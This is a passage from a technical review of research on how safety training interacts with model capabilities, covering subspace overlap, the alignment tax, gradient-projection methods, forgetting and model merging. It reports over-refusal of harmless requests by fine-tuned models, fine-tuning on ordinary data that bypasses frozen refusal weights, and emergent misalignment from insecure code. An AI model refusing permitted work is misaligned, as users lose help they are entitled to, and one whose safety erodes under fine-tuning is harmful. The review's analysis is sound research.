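| Original | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

The exam has four options per question, so a model that knew nothing could score 25% by guessing. A score of 9.3% suggests that the fully fine-tuned model often did not answer, and Mou and colleagues found that such models frequently refused harmless requests. Much of the apparent capability loss may therefore be excessive refusal.

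They attribute LoRA's advantage to its updates being nearly orthogonal to the original weights. For each weight matrix, they define a similarity score as the largest inner product between the top eight right singular vectors of the update and those of the original weights. For the five matrices with the highest scores in each model, the score was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

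Because this score depends on the basis, it only bounds the overlap. A score below 0.1 puts MSO below 0.08, and a score above 0.4 puts it above 0.02. These ranges overlap, so the published figures do not prove that full fine-tuning has the higher MSO. The contrast is large and may well be real, but the principal angles would show whether it is.

The LoRA figure is also close to chance. For two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 inner products would typically be about 0.04, and the largest over all of a model's 200 or so matrices about 0.06. LoRA might give nearly random values because the right singular vectors of an update *BA* lie in the space spanned by the rows of *A*, which start out random. If training changes *A* only a little, the update will be nearly perpendicular to the main input directions of the original weights, whatever the training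 data. Measuring the similarity before training would show how much of the orthogonality comes from the random start.

Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates on finance and code. Of the three updates, the safety update had the lowest similarity to the original weights and did the least damage to general performance. Something about the data therefore seems to matter, but with only three updates, the least similar one would also be the least damaging one time in three by chance.

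Even exact orthogonality to the top eight directions would not rule out interference. The original weights have thousands of other input directions, and Mou and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that the update is orthogonal to all the directions the capability uses. Interference depends on whether the activations on, say, mathematics problems have a component along the update's input directions. Mou and colleagues come closer to testing this when they compare activations before and after training. LoRA refusal training shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks, even though the LoRA weight updates were larger in most layers. This is better evidence for their explanation than the similarity score is.

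High similarity did not always come with capability loss, either. Full fine-tuning of the same Llama model with DPO on a mixture of safety and general data slightly raised its exam score to 55.0 and its mathematics score to 47.4, but its coding score fell from 68.6 to 64.5.

There is also evidence that near-orthogonality can be a bad sign. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes "intruder dimensions", which are leading singular vectors of a LoRA-tuned matrix that are nearly orthogonal to every singular vector of the original matrix. They correlate strongly with forgetting, and scaling them down reduces forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) therefore treats them as a cause of forgetting. LoRA still usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, so these findings don't contradict the capability scores that Mou and colleagues report,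 but they do make orthogonality a doubtful explanation for those scores.

### Which contradictions remain

Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights on the input side, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another on the output side. Their findings are compatible, and would be even if both had compared the same side. Suppose the main direction of the original weights is $e_1$, and safety training and mathematics training both change the weights along $e_2$. Each update is then perpendicular to that main direction, but the two updates overlap completely.

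Wei and colleagues' results fit both. The main refusal directions serve general purposes, as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect, and a small remainder matters mostly for refusals. It is less clear whether this remainder is a property of the model or of the prompts used to find it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether different safety datasets identify the same regions of the weights, and concluded that safety is unlikely to have a consistently identifiable region.

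Yang and colleagues' approach is harder to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because both compare harmful updates with the alignment update in Llama-2 7B. Yang and colleagues treat the part of an update along the alignment direction as safe. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a harmful update within the top half of the alignment directions, harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.61, more than with random directions. Part of the explanation is that two updates can share output directions and still have a cosine of zero if they respond to different inputs. This explanation works if Yang and colleagues project onto a single direction, but their printed formula, applied to a weight matrix, projects onto all the matrix's output directions. For a full-rank square matrix, these span the whole space, which would leave nothing to penalise. The code therefore presumably does something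 else.

The disagreement between Zhou and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues is also unresolved. Zhou and colleagues filtered a safety update and removed only the damage it caused, while Ponkshe and colleagues filtered a harmful or mixed update and removed useful learning too. Both results could hold, because the first group built its subspace from activations on refusals and the second from weight updates. It would take little work to rerun the method of Zhou and colleagues with a random subspace of the same size, which would test whether their choice of subspace matters.

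Failing to find a safety subspace doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that ordinary activations mix many features together, and proves, under its own assumptions, that the error of searching these activations for a safety subspace cannot fall below a certain level. It proposes searching instead among the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as many features that are each rarely active.

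### Shared directions and shared functions

Two updates that overlap change the same directions, but they may not change the same behaviour. In these experiments, mathematics training and harmful training overlap strongly but teach very different things. To learn what a direction does, researchers have to change the model along it and compare the result with that of an equally large change along other directions.

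Low overlap does not guarantee safety either. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as important for refusals, then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on everyday instructions from Alpaca. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of the model's weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, attack success reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. The model stopped refusing most attacks even though the update had zero overlap with the frozen weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. Measuring overlap only with the weights behind current refusals would miss this kind of safety loss.

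## Can the angle between safety and capability directions predict the alignment tax?

If one angle could predict the alignment tax, developers could estimate how much capability a model would lose to safety training before they begin it. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) sets out a theory in which this is possible. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in activation space.

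### The tax as a squared projection

Let $\delta$ be the change that safety training makes to a model's activations. Young represents safety by a unit vector $v$, so the gain in safety is $\Delta S=\langle v,\delta\rangle$. A capability's direction $c$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the activations, scaled to length one, so a small $\delta$ changes the capability by $\Delta C=\langle c,\delta\rangle$. The size of the change is limited by $\|\delta\|\le B$, which stands in for the KL penalty that many training methods use to keep a model close to its starting point.

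The tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the subspace spanned by the capability directions. For a single capability direction at an angle $\alpha$ to the safety direction, $\tau=\cos^2\alpha$.

To find the trade-off, we can split the safety direction into a part along $c$ and a part along a perpendicular unit vector $u$, so that $v=c\cos\alpha+u\sin\alpha$. The component of $\delta$ along $c$ is $\Delta C$, which leaves at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$ for the component along $u$. Therefore

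$$\Delta S\le\Delta C\cos\alpha+\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}\,\sin\alpha$$

A $\delta$ that spends the whole budget on these two directions reaches the bound. Rearranging and squaring gives an ellipse:

$$\Delta S^2-2\,\Delta S\,\Delta C\cos\alpha+\Delta C^2=B^2\sin^2\alpha$$

If capability must not change ($\Delta C=0$), the largest safety gain is $B\sin\alpha$, or $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Young calls this the tax-free part of the budget. It shrinks slowly as the tax rate $\tau$ rises, and at a rate of 0.5 it is still 71% of the budget.

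### The missing sign

The tax rate does not say whether safety training helps or harms the capability. Compare a capability at 60° to the safety direction with one at 120°:

| | 60° | 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest safety gain with the capability held fixed | 0.87*B* | 0.87*B* |
| Capability change if the whole budget goes to safety | +0.5*B* | −0.5*B* |
| Largest safety gain without capability loss | *B* | 0.87*B* |

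At 60° there is no alignment tax in the ordinary sense, because maximizing safety also improves the capability. Principal angles also ignore sign, so they cannot distinguish 60° from 120°.

Young's description of the worst case has the same problem. Young says that when the tax rate is near 1, safety and capability point in nearly the same direction and any safety gain reduces capability by almost as much. But at 0° the formula gives $\Delta S=\Delta C$, so the two rise together. Capability falls by as much as safety rises only at 180°, where the tax rate is also 1. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation. A safety direction that suppresses those skills would point away from the capability direction, so Young's conclusion may be right here, but supporting it requires the signed angle.

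Other methods keep the sign of the cosine. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) scores each attention head by $(1-\cos\varphi)/2$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between its safety and capability gradients. The score is 0.25 at 60° and 0.75 at 120°. The projection that Sun, Liu and colleagues use in SAVeR² leaves the safety gradient unchanged at 60° and keeps 0.87 of its length at 120°, as in the last row of the table. With several capabilities, a forecast needs a signed cosine for each, because safety training could improve one and harm another.

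### Wider models and the irreducible tax

Young divides the tax rate into two parts, $\tau=\tau_0+R(d)$, where *d* is the width of the model. The irreducible part $\tau_0$ comes from the tasks themselves. Besides persuasion, Young suggests advanced chemistry as an example, because legitimate work may require the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. The remainder $R(d)$ arises because a model packs many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some of them overlap by accident. It is proportional to $m'/d$, where $m'$ counts the directions involved in these overlaps, so it shrinks as the model gets wider.

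For random directions, the rate follows from the average squared cosine, which is 1/*d*. A hundred unrelated capability directions would add about 0.024 to the tax rate at a width of 4,096 and 0.012 at a width of 8,192. By Young's formula, 0.024 uses only 1.2% of the safety budget. If real overlaps resemble random ones, the part of the tax that scaling removes is already small in current models. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured features, so the exact rate may not hold.

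To test this, Young proposes measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models of different widths. A rate that levels off above zero would indicate an irreducible tax.

### Two safety objectives

The same geometry applies to two safety objectives, $v_1$ and $v_2$, when a capability $c$ must stay fixed. Only the parts of the objectives perpendicular to $c$ still matter, and the angle $\theta$ between those parts satisfies

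$$\cos\theta=\frac{\rho-a_1a_2}{\sqrt{(1-a_1^2)(1-a_2^2)}}$$

where $\rho=\langle v_1,v_2\rangle$ and $a_i=\langle c,v_i\rangle$. Statisticians know this as a partial correlation. Young's example is harmlessness and helpfulness, which might depend on reasoning with opposite signs.

Suppose the capability direction is $c=(1,0)$ and the two objectives have directions $v_1=(0.8,0.6)$ and $v_2=(-0.8,0.6)$. The objectives conflict slightly, with a cosine of −0.28. Once the capability is fixed, only the second coordinate can change, so the objectives agree perfectly and $\cos\theta=1$.

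Young says that when $a_1$ and $a_2$ have opposite signs, preserving the capability "strictly improves" the trade-off between the objectives. This can't be true of the outcomes a model can reach, because a constraint only removes options. In the example, moving along the second axis gains 0.6*B* on both objectives with or without the constraint. The constraint rules out outcomes such as gaining *B* on the first objective while losing 0.28*B* on the second. It may still be useful if training would otherwise lead to a bad outcome.

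Even the angle doesn't always improve. With $\rho=-0.9$, $a_1=0.3$ and $a_2=-0.1$, the cosine goes from −0.90 to −0.92.

### Evidence on the angle

Young reports no experiments, and no later study seems to have tested the predictions directly. One could do so by measuring the signed cosine between the safety direction and each of several capability directions, running ordinary safety training, and checking whether the capabilities with the most negative cosines fell the most.

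*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) comes closest to measuring this angle. Its safety direction is the average difference between activations for refusal and compliance over 520 pairs, and its reasoning direction separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The cosine between them was consistently negative, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. This is roughly ten times what random directions would give in 4,096 dimensions, but real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, so the magnitude expected by chance is higher.

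Squaring the cosine of -0.13 gives a tax rate of 0.017, so holding reasoning fixed would take less than 1% of the safety budget. But using the whole budget on safety would lower reasoning by 0.13*B. The tax rate makes the conflict look negligible and drops the minus sign, which the paper treats as evidence of a small but systematic loss. The study concerns safety loss from reasoning training and does not test whether the cosine predicts an alignment tax.

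Cosines between weight-space directions are harder to interpret. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares gradients with the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pretrained weights. Over all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006, which the paper attributes to the near-orthogonality of vectors in high dimensions. But random directions in a billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, around 200 times smaller.

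As a remedy, the paper uses only the 1,000 weights that alignment changed most. In one matrix of a Qwen model, this raised the average cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. The larger values were not more informative, since the accompanying correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the full cosine.

The theory also describes only small changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. It compares training updates with a gradient that points towards misalignment. At the first step, harmless chat data was more closely aligned with that gradient than insecure code was, so anyone using the initial angle to predict which dataset would cause misalignment would have chosen the harmless chat data. By the end of training on insecure code or similar data, the cosine had fallen to between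 0.003 and 0.004, which is a seventh to a fifth of the first-step value for insecure code.

The closest thing to a test of the width prediction also provides weak evidence. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) found a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness scores across eight Pythia models of different sizes. Dividing both scores by model width changed the correlation to +0.963, but Amin notes that dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce a positive correlation by itself. The models were base models without safety training, so the comparison provides little evidence about the alignment tax.

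Young's use of a single average $\delta$ for all inputs may be an even bigger problem. Refusal training can change activations on harmful prompts much more than on harmless ones, as Mou and colleagues found with LoRA. If training barely changes activations on mathematics problems, it will do little harm to mathematical ability, whatever the angle.

### Projecting away from general activations

Intervention experiments test overlap by removing the shared part of the safety update and checking whether the tax falls. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called NSPO. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

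NSPO first runs about 1,000 general, mathematics and coding examples through the original model and collects the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix *K*. It then finds the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which are directions that the general examples hardly use. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these directions, NSPO replaces each safety gradient *G* with

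$$G\,\hat U\hat U^\top$$

An update built from such gradients gives almost zero when multiplied by *K*, so the layer's outputs on the general examples stay nearly the same. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero and every layer had this protection, the model's answers to those examples would not change, however large the update. Making two gradients orthogonal is a weaker protection because it preserves a capability only for small steps.

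Niu and colleagues trained two chat models on 11,000 safety prompts, with a safety classifier supplying the rewards:

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Knowledge exam | School maths | Competition maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 |
| With NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 |
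| With NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 |

With the projection, the largest drop on Niu and colleagues' seven capability tests was about three points, in Llama's win rate at following instructions. Without the projection or a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but substantially reduced their capabilities. Adding only the KL penalty protected capabilities but weakened the safety gains. Using the projection was therefore better than leaving it out.

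Young suggests that methods like NSPO may work because most capabilities are nearly perpendicular to safety. But in Young's theory, safety training would then do little harm to capabilities even without a projection, which is not what happened with plain GRPO. Perhaps plain GRPO moved the activations in directions that weren't needed for safety, or the changes were too large for a first-order theory to be accurate.

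It is also unclear how much the choice of protected directions matters. Niu and colleagues tried building *K* from only one kind of data for the Qwen model. The average score over the seven capability tests was 59.2 with coding data and 59.3 with mathematics data, general data, or the mixture. Mathematics data protected coding as well as coding data did, with coding scores of 24.5 and 24.4. Niu and colleagues recommend the mixture, but its average was only 0.01 points above the next best.

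The tasks might use mostly the same input directions, in which case any of these datasets would protect all of them. Or the projection might help only because it restricts the update. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions would be a useful control, but NSPO does not include one. The control should also match the size of the final update. General examples and safety prompts probably share their strongest activation directions, so removing those directions would shrink the gradient more than removing random ones.

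Niu and colleagues report that NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO, which would count against the idea that NSPO works by making smaller updates. But they base this on t-SNE plots, and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

### Removing a few capability gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove far fewer directions. In their method, OGPSA, the capability subspace comes from just two gradients, one on 200 examples of helpful answers and one on 200 examples of truthful ones. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are an orthonormal basis for it, the projected safety gradient is

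$$\tilde g=g-\langle g,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g,u_2\rangle u_2$$

OGPSA recomputes the two directions every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and every 5 steps during DPO. These are the results after both stages of safety training:

| Model | Jailbreak resistance (StrongReject) | Refusals of toxic prompts (WildChat, %) | Short factual questions | Following instructions | Knowledge exam |
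|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

For Llama, OGPSA recovered about 60% of the loss in instruction following, but it also reduced safety somewhat, so part of the recovery could come from weaker safety training. The Qwen result is easier to interpret because jailbreak resistance rose slightly while instruction following returned almost to its original level, although the knowledge score fell a little further.

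The headline result is less convincing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks and report that OGPSA raises Llama's average gain from 19.7% to 33.0%. This improvement depends on one benchmark of short factual questions, where Llama's initial score is only 1.9, so small changes become large percentages. The score falls to 0.3 (−85%) with ordinary safety training and rises to 3.3 (+73%) with OGPSA. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 31.4% with ordinary safety training and 28.6% with OGPSA. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also warn against relying on the aggregate alone.

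Their ablations are more informative. These are for supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen model:

| Directions removed | Short factual questions | Following instructions | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.2 | 58.0 | 91.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.7 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Both | 3.6 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| Both, never recomputed | 1.0 | 58.0 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics only | 3.4 | 60.6 | 91.2 |

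OGPSA has no random-direction control, but this matters less than it would for NSPO. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions would contain practically none of the safety gradient, so removing them should have no effect. The helpfulness direction also had little effect, which further suggests that the choice of direction matters.

However, the directions are not specific to the capability they come from. A gradient from school mathematics protected factual recall almost as well as one from truthful answers, and the truthfulness gradient helped instruction following more than the helpfulness gradient did. The mathematics and truthfulness gradients may share a direction for giving a direct answer. Safety training might push against that direction and make the model decline harmless questions. If so, part of the tax on factual questions would be excessive refusal. Counting refusals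 on the factual recall benchmark would test this.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tested Gradient Projection Memory, an older method that builds its protected subspace from activations, as NSPO does. It raised the instruction-following score to 61.9 but the factual score to only 1.1. Protecting activation directions may therefore prevent different kinds of damage than protecting gradient directions.

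### Overlap as a cause and as a predictor

OGPSA gives reasonable evidence that overlap causes part of the alignment tax, because removing a tiny, carefully chosen part of the gradient reduced the damage. The evidence from NSPO is weaker, since its projection could also help for reasons unrelated to capability directions. Neither study establishes that overlap is the main cause. With OGPSA, Llama still lost almost ten points in instruction following, which could come from larger steps, from capabilities outside the two reference sets, or from the content of the refusal data.

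Both papers also write their updates as plain gradient steps. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. This can give an orthogonal gradient a component along the protected directions, so the projection may be less complete in practice than in theory.

Overlap is harder to use for predicting the tax than for reducing it. Neither study reports the angle between safety and capability gradients alongside the resulting capability loss, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues list diagnostics for gradient conflict as future work. In their fine-tuning ablation, directions computed once at the start gave almost no protection, while recomputing them every 30 steps worked well. Training lasted roughly 230 steps, so the relevant directions seem to have changed early. A single angle measured before training would probably miss most of the interference that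 OGPSA removes.

### Trade-offs between values

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen study broader values than refusal but measure only behaviour. They asked four models to judge actions in everyday scenarios, before and after prompting or fine-tuning the models towards or away from a target value such as security or power. They calculated how much each of ten values shifted in each scenario, then the Spearman correlation between the shifts for every pair of values. The tax is higher when values shift together, whether the side effects are good or bad.

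The overall score is the Frobenius norm of the ten-by-ten correlation matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by $\sqrt{10}$. As printed, this formula can't give a score below 1, because each value has a correlation of 1 with itself. The reported scores range from about 0.10 to 0.16, so the calculation presumably leaves out the diagonal. If so, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values.

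Chen and Shen fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to value power less. DPO produced gains of 0.10 or more at five of six checkpoints, with alignment taxes of 0.13 to 0.16 at those five. Supervised fine-tuning had lower taxes, 0.10 to 0.13, but it moved the target value in the wrong direction at four of six checkpoints, so its lower tax may just reflect less successful training.

The study does not compare directions in weights, gradients or activations, so it can't show whether overlapping subspaces cause values to move together. Its data could help test Young's theory, though. If the theory holds, values whose directions have a large positive cosine should rise and fall together after fine-tuning, and values with a negative cosine should move in opposite directions.

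## Does overlap between weight subspaces predict forgetting?

Projection methods such as OGPSA assume that a new round of training does less damage if it avoids the directions that earlier skills depend on. If so, the overlap between two tasks' subspaces should predict forgetting, which is the drop in performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. Researchers have mostly tested this on image classification and standard language tasks, not on value training. Some studies have found that more overlap goes with more forgetting, while others have found that it goes with less.

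### A law with an unexpected sign

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal F=\alpha\,(1-\cos^2\theta_{\min})+\beta=\alpha\sin^2\theta_{\min}+\beta$$

Here $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest principal angle between the gradient subspaces of the two tasks, and α and β are constants Steele fits to data. The fitted α is positive, so the formula gives the least forgetting when the tasks share a direction and the most when their subspaces are perpendicular, which is the opposite of what projection methods assume.

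The formula closely fits synthetic tasks. Steele generated gradient matrices with chosen angles between them and found a correlation of 0.994 between $\sin^2\theta_{\min}$ and forgetting, with fitted values α = 1.93 and β = −0.07. However, Steele does not explain how forgetting was calculated from these matrices, so the fit may partly reflect how the tasks were constructed.

The fitted constants also don't carry over to real tasks. Steele divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, into ten tasks of ten classes each and trained an image model on them in sequence. The average angle was about 60°, for which the formula gives forgetting of 1.38, but accuracy dropped by only 0.135.

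Across pairs of these image tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so the model tended to forget less when the angle was larger. But there were only 8 to 10 pairs. With eight, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to 0.3, so the true correlation could be negative or positive.

Steele then repeated the comparison for each layer and found a positive correlation in six of seven layers, with an overall correlation of 0.525. These results are weaker support than they seem because the seven layers aren't independent tests. Forgetting is a property of the whole model, so all the layers share the same forgetting score for a given pair of tasks.

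Steele attributes the negative correlation between angle and forgetting to task difficulty. Tasks that rely on similar pretrained features have small angles between them and transfer more easily, so the model forgets them less. But this would make forgetting increase with the angle, so it can't explain a negative correlation. Examining layers separately doesn't control for difficulty, because a task's difficulty is the same for every layer.

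### Does the derivation support the formula?

The derivation starts from the same calculus as the usual account. If *g* is the gradient of the earlier task's error, Δ is the later update, and *L* limits the curvature, Steele bounds the forgetting by

$$\|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta_{\min}+\tfrac L2\|\Delta\|^2$$

This bound falls as the angle grows. The next line replaces it, without justification, with $\alpha\sin^2\theta_{\min}+\beta$, which rises with the angle. At 0° the sine term is zero, so β would have to be as large as the original bound's maximum, which would make the sine term unnecessary. The theorem also requires β to be at least zero, but the fitted value is slightly negative.

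Steele acknowledges that the experiments, not the proof, determine the sign of α. The sign causes confusion elsewhere in the paper, where Steele writes that projecting gradients away from earlier tasks drives $1-\cos^2\theta_{\min}$ to zero. Perpendicular subspaces make it 1, so the law, taken literally, implies that projection methods maximise forgetting.

A comparison with O-LoRA, which pushes the LoRA updates for different tasks to be orthogonal, could have tested this, but the average angle was about 60° both with and without O-LoRA. The experiment therefore hardly changed the quantity that the law depends on, and we would expect almost no difference in forgetting whatever the sign of α. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% without it, which is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.73).

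Steele concludes that the tasks were already close to orthogonal, which seems too strong given that the squared cosine at 60° is 0.25. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) enforces strict orthogonality and reports that this alone does not keep the meanings of merged adapters separate. That result is not about forgetting, but it also shows orthogonality doing less than expected.

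The law also predicts that LoRA rank hardly affects forgetting when the angles are large. On the image tasks, forgetting was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16, so this prediction holds only loosely.

### Why forgetting can peak at 45°

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out exactly how forgetting depends on the angles in a simple case. A linear model with more weights than it needs trains fully on one task and then fully on another, and a single set of weights can solve both.

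Suppose two tasks each have only one input direction, $x_1$ for the first and $x_2$ for the second, where both are unit vectors and the angle between them is θ. Training on a task corrects the weights only along that task's direction, so the error left in the weights after the first task is perpendicular to $x_1$. If this error has length *a*, its component along $x_2$ is $a\sin\theta$, and the second task moves the weights by that amount along $x_2$. The component of this movement along $x_1$ is $a\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is the model's resulting prediction error on the first task.

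The sine says how much the second task still has to change, and the cosine says how much of that change affects the first task. With several principal angles, the forgetting, averaged over both tasks, is at most

$$\tfrac12\max_i\;\cos^2\theta_i\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

when the data and the ideal weights have length at most one. This is zero at 0° and 90°, and highest at 45°. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites earlier evidence that intermediate similarity is also the hardest case for modern neural networks.

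Projection methods focus on the cosine factor, and Steele's law includes only the sine factor. Each gives the right direction of change over half of the range, the sine below 45° and the cosine above it. Steele's image tasks had angles from 45° to 71°, where $\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the negative correlation is what this theory predicts. But with so few task pairs, the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

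The result also shows why one summary of the angles is not enough. The planes *P* and *Q* from the earlier example have angles of 0° and 90°, while *P* and *R* have two angles of 45°. Both pairs have an MSO of 0.5, but the bound on forgetting is zero for the first pair and as high as possible for the second pair. The smallest angle alone is not enough either. It is 0° for both angles of 0° and 90°, which allow no forgetting, and angles of 0° and 45°, which allow the maximum.

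The angle at which forgetting is worst changes if training alternates between the tasks. After five rounds on each task, that angle is about 18° instead of 45°, although the worst-case forgetting is only 0.02 instead of 0.125. Developers who alternate between safety and capability training might therefore find that closely related directions take longest to converge.

For value training, the most doubtful assumption is that one set of weights can solve both tasks. Suppose two tasks have the same input direction, but the first requires an output of 1 and the second an output of −1. The angle between them is 0°, yet training on the second task completely undoes the first. Training a model to refuse certain requests and later to comply with them creates this kind of conflict. Other measures of task similarity can give different results. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting increased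 as a later task shared fewer classes with the first. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that forgetting can rise or fall as the distance between the tasks' ideal weights grows, depending on the other tasks in the sequence.

### Overlap that helps when merging models

Model merging combines models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. The simplest method, task arithmetic, sums their weight updates, scales the result and adds it to the original weights. If sharing directions caused only interference, tasks with separate subspaces should merge best.

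Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, found something closer to the opposite. They merged versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each fine-tuned on a different image classification task. They then compared each task's update $\Delta_t$ with the merged update using the subspace alignment ratio:

$$\mathrm{SAR}=\frac{\|U_kU_k^\top\Delta_t\|_F}{\|\Delta_t\|_F}$$

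The columns of $U_k$ are the top *k* left singular vectors of the merged update, with *k* just large enough to reproduce that update to within 5%. With this $U_k$, the square root of the energy-kept ratio ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of each task's accuracy gain that survived merging. The ordinary cosine between the same updates had no clear correlation with that share.

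Part of the 0.88 may arise because the merged update includes each task's own update, so a task with a large update will tend to dominate both the merged subspace and the merged model's behaviour. The comparisons between tasks are more informative about overlap. Related tasks, such as two sets of satellite images, aligned well with each other and merged well. The tasks of recognising car models, textures and scenes aligned poorly with the other tasks and lost more of their gain when merged.

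Marczak and colleagues also made all the singular values of the merged update equal, so that its weaker directions counted as much as its stronger ones. This increased the alignment ratio and raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 75.4% to 90.6%, compared with 94.6% for the separate models. With 20 tasks, replacing some of the weakest shared directions with task-specific ones raised accuracy further, from 79.6% to 82.4%.

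In a broader test, *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 28 measures to predict how well 190 pairs of image models would merge. On pairs that included a task not used to fit the sum, a weighted sum of the measures had a correlation of between 0.45 and 0.70 with the merged accuracy, depending on the model and the merging method.

Overlap between the top ten right singular vectors of the two updates had a positive weight for all five merging methods and both model sizes. But the distance between the models' gradients had a negative weight almost three times as large in magnitude. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while leaving out the subspace measures lowered it by 0.01 to 0.05. Overlap therefore seems to be a modest predictor of successful merging, and agreement between gradients seems to be a stronger one.

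*Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025), by contrast, describes updates with large shared subspaces as poorly aligned, and selects models with as little overlap as possible. But merging combines models trained separately rather than in sequence, so success at merging is only indirect evidence about forgetting.

### New directions in the weights

All the measures so far compare one task with another. Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned matrix with the original, which requires no data or update from an earlier task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al.) does this by counting the intruder dimensions mentioned earlier.

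Their rule has three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the top *k* singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, normally ten, and find each one's highest cosine with any singular vector of the original matrix. (The cosines should be absolute values, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.)
3. Count the vector as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a threshold ε, and add up the counts over all matrices.

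An intruder can lie within the space spanned by the original singular vectors. A vector spread evenly over all 4,096 original directions has a cosine of only 0.016 with each one. The principal angle between that vector and the whole original space is 0°, so the rule has to compare individual vectors.

The intruder test is vulnerable to the instability of singular vectors. With ε = 0.5, an even mixture of five original directions would count as an intruder, even if it arose only because their singular values were nearly equal. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the top ten vectors, which suggests that such false alarms are rare.

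For the language model RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 with forgetting (higher error on text like the model's original training data) across learning rates and stages of training. For the larger LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

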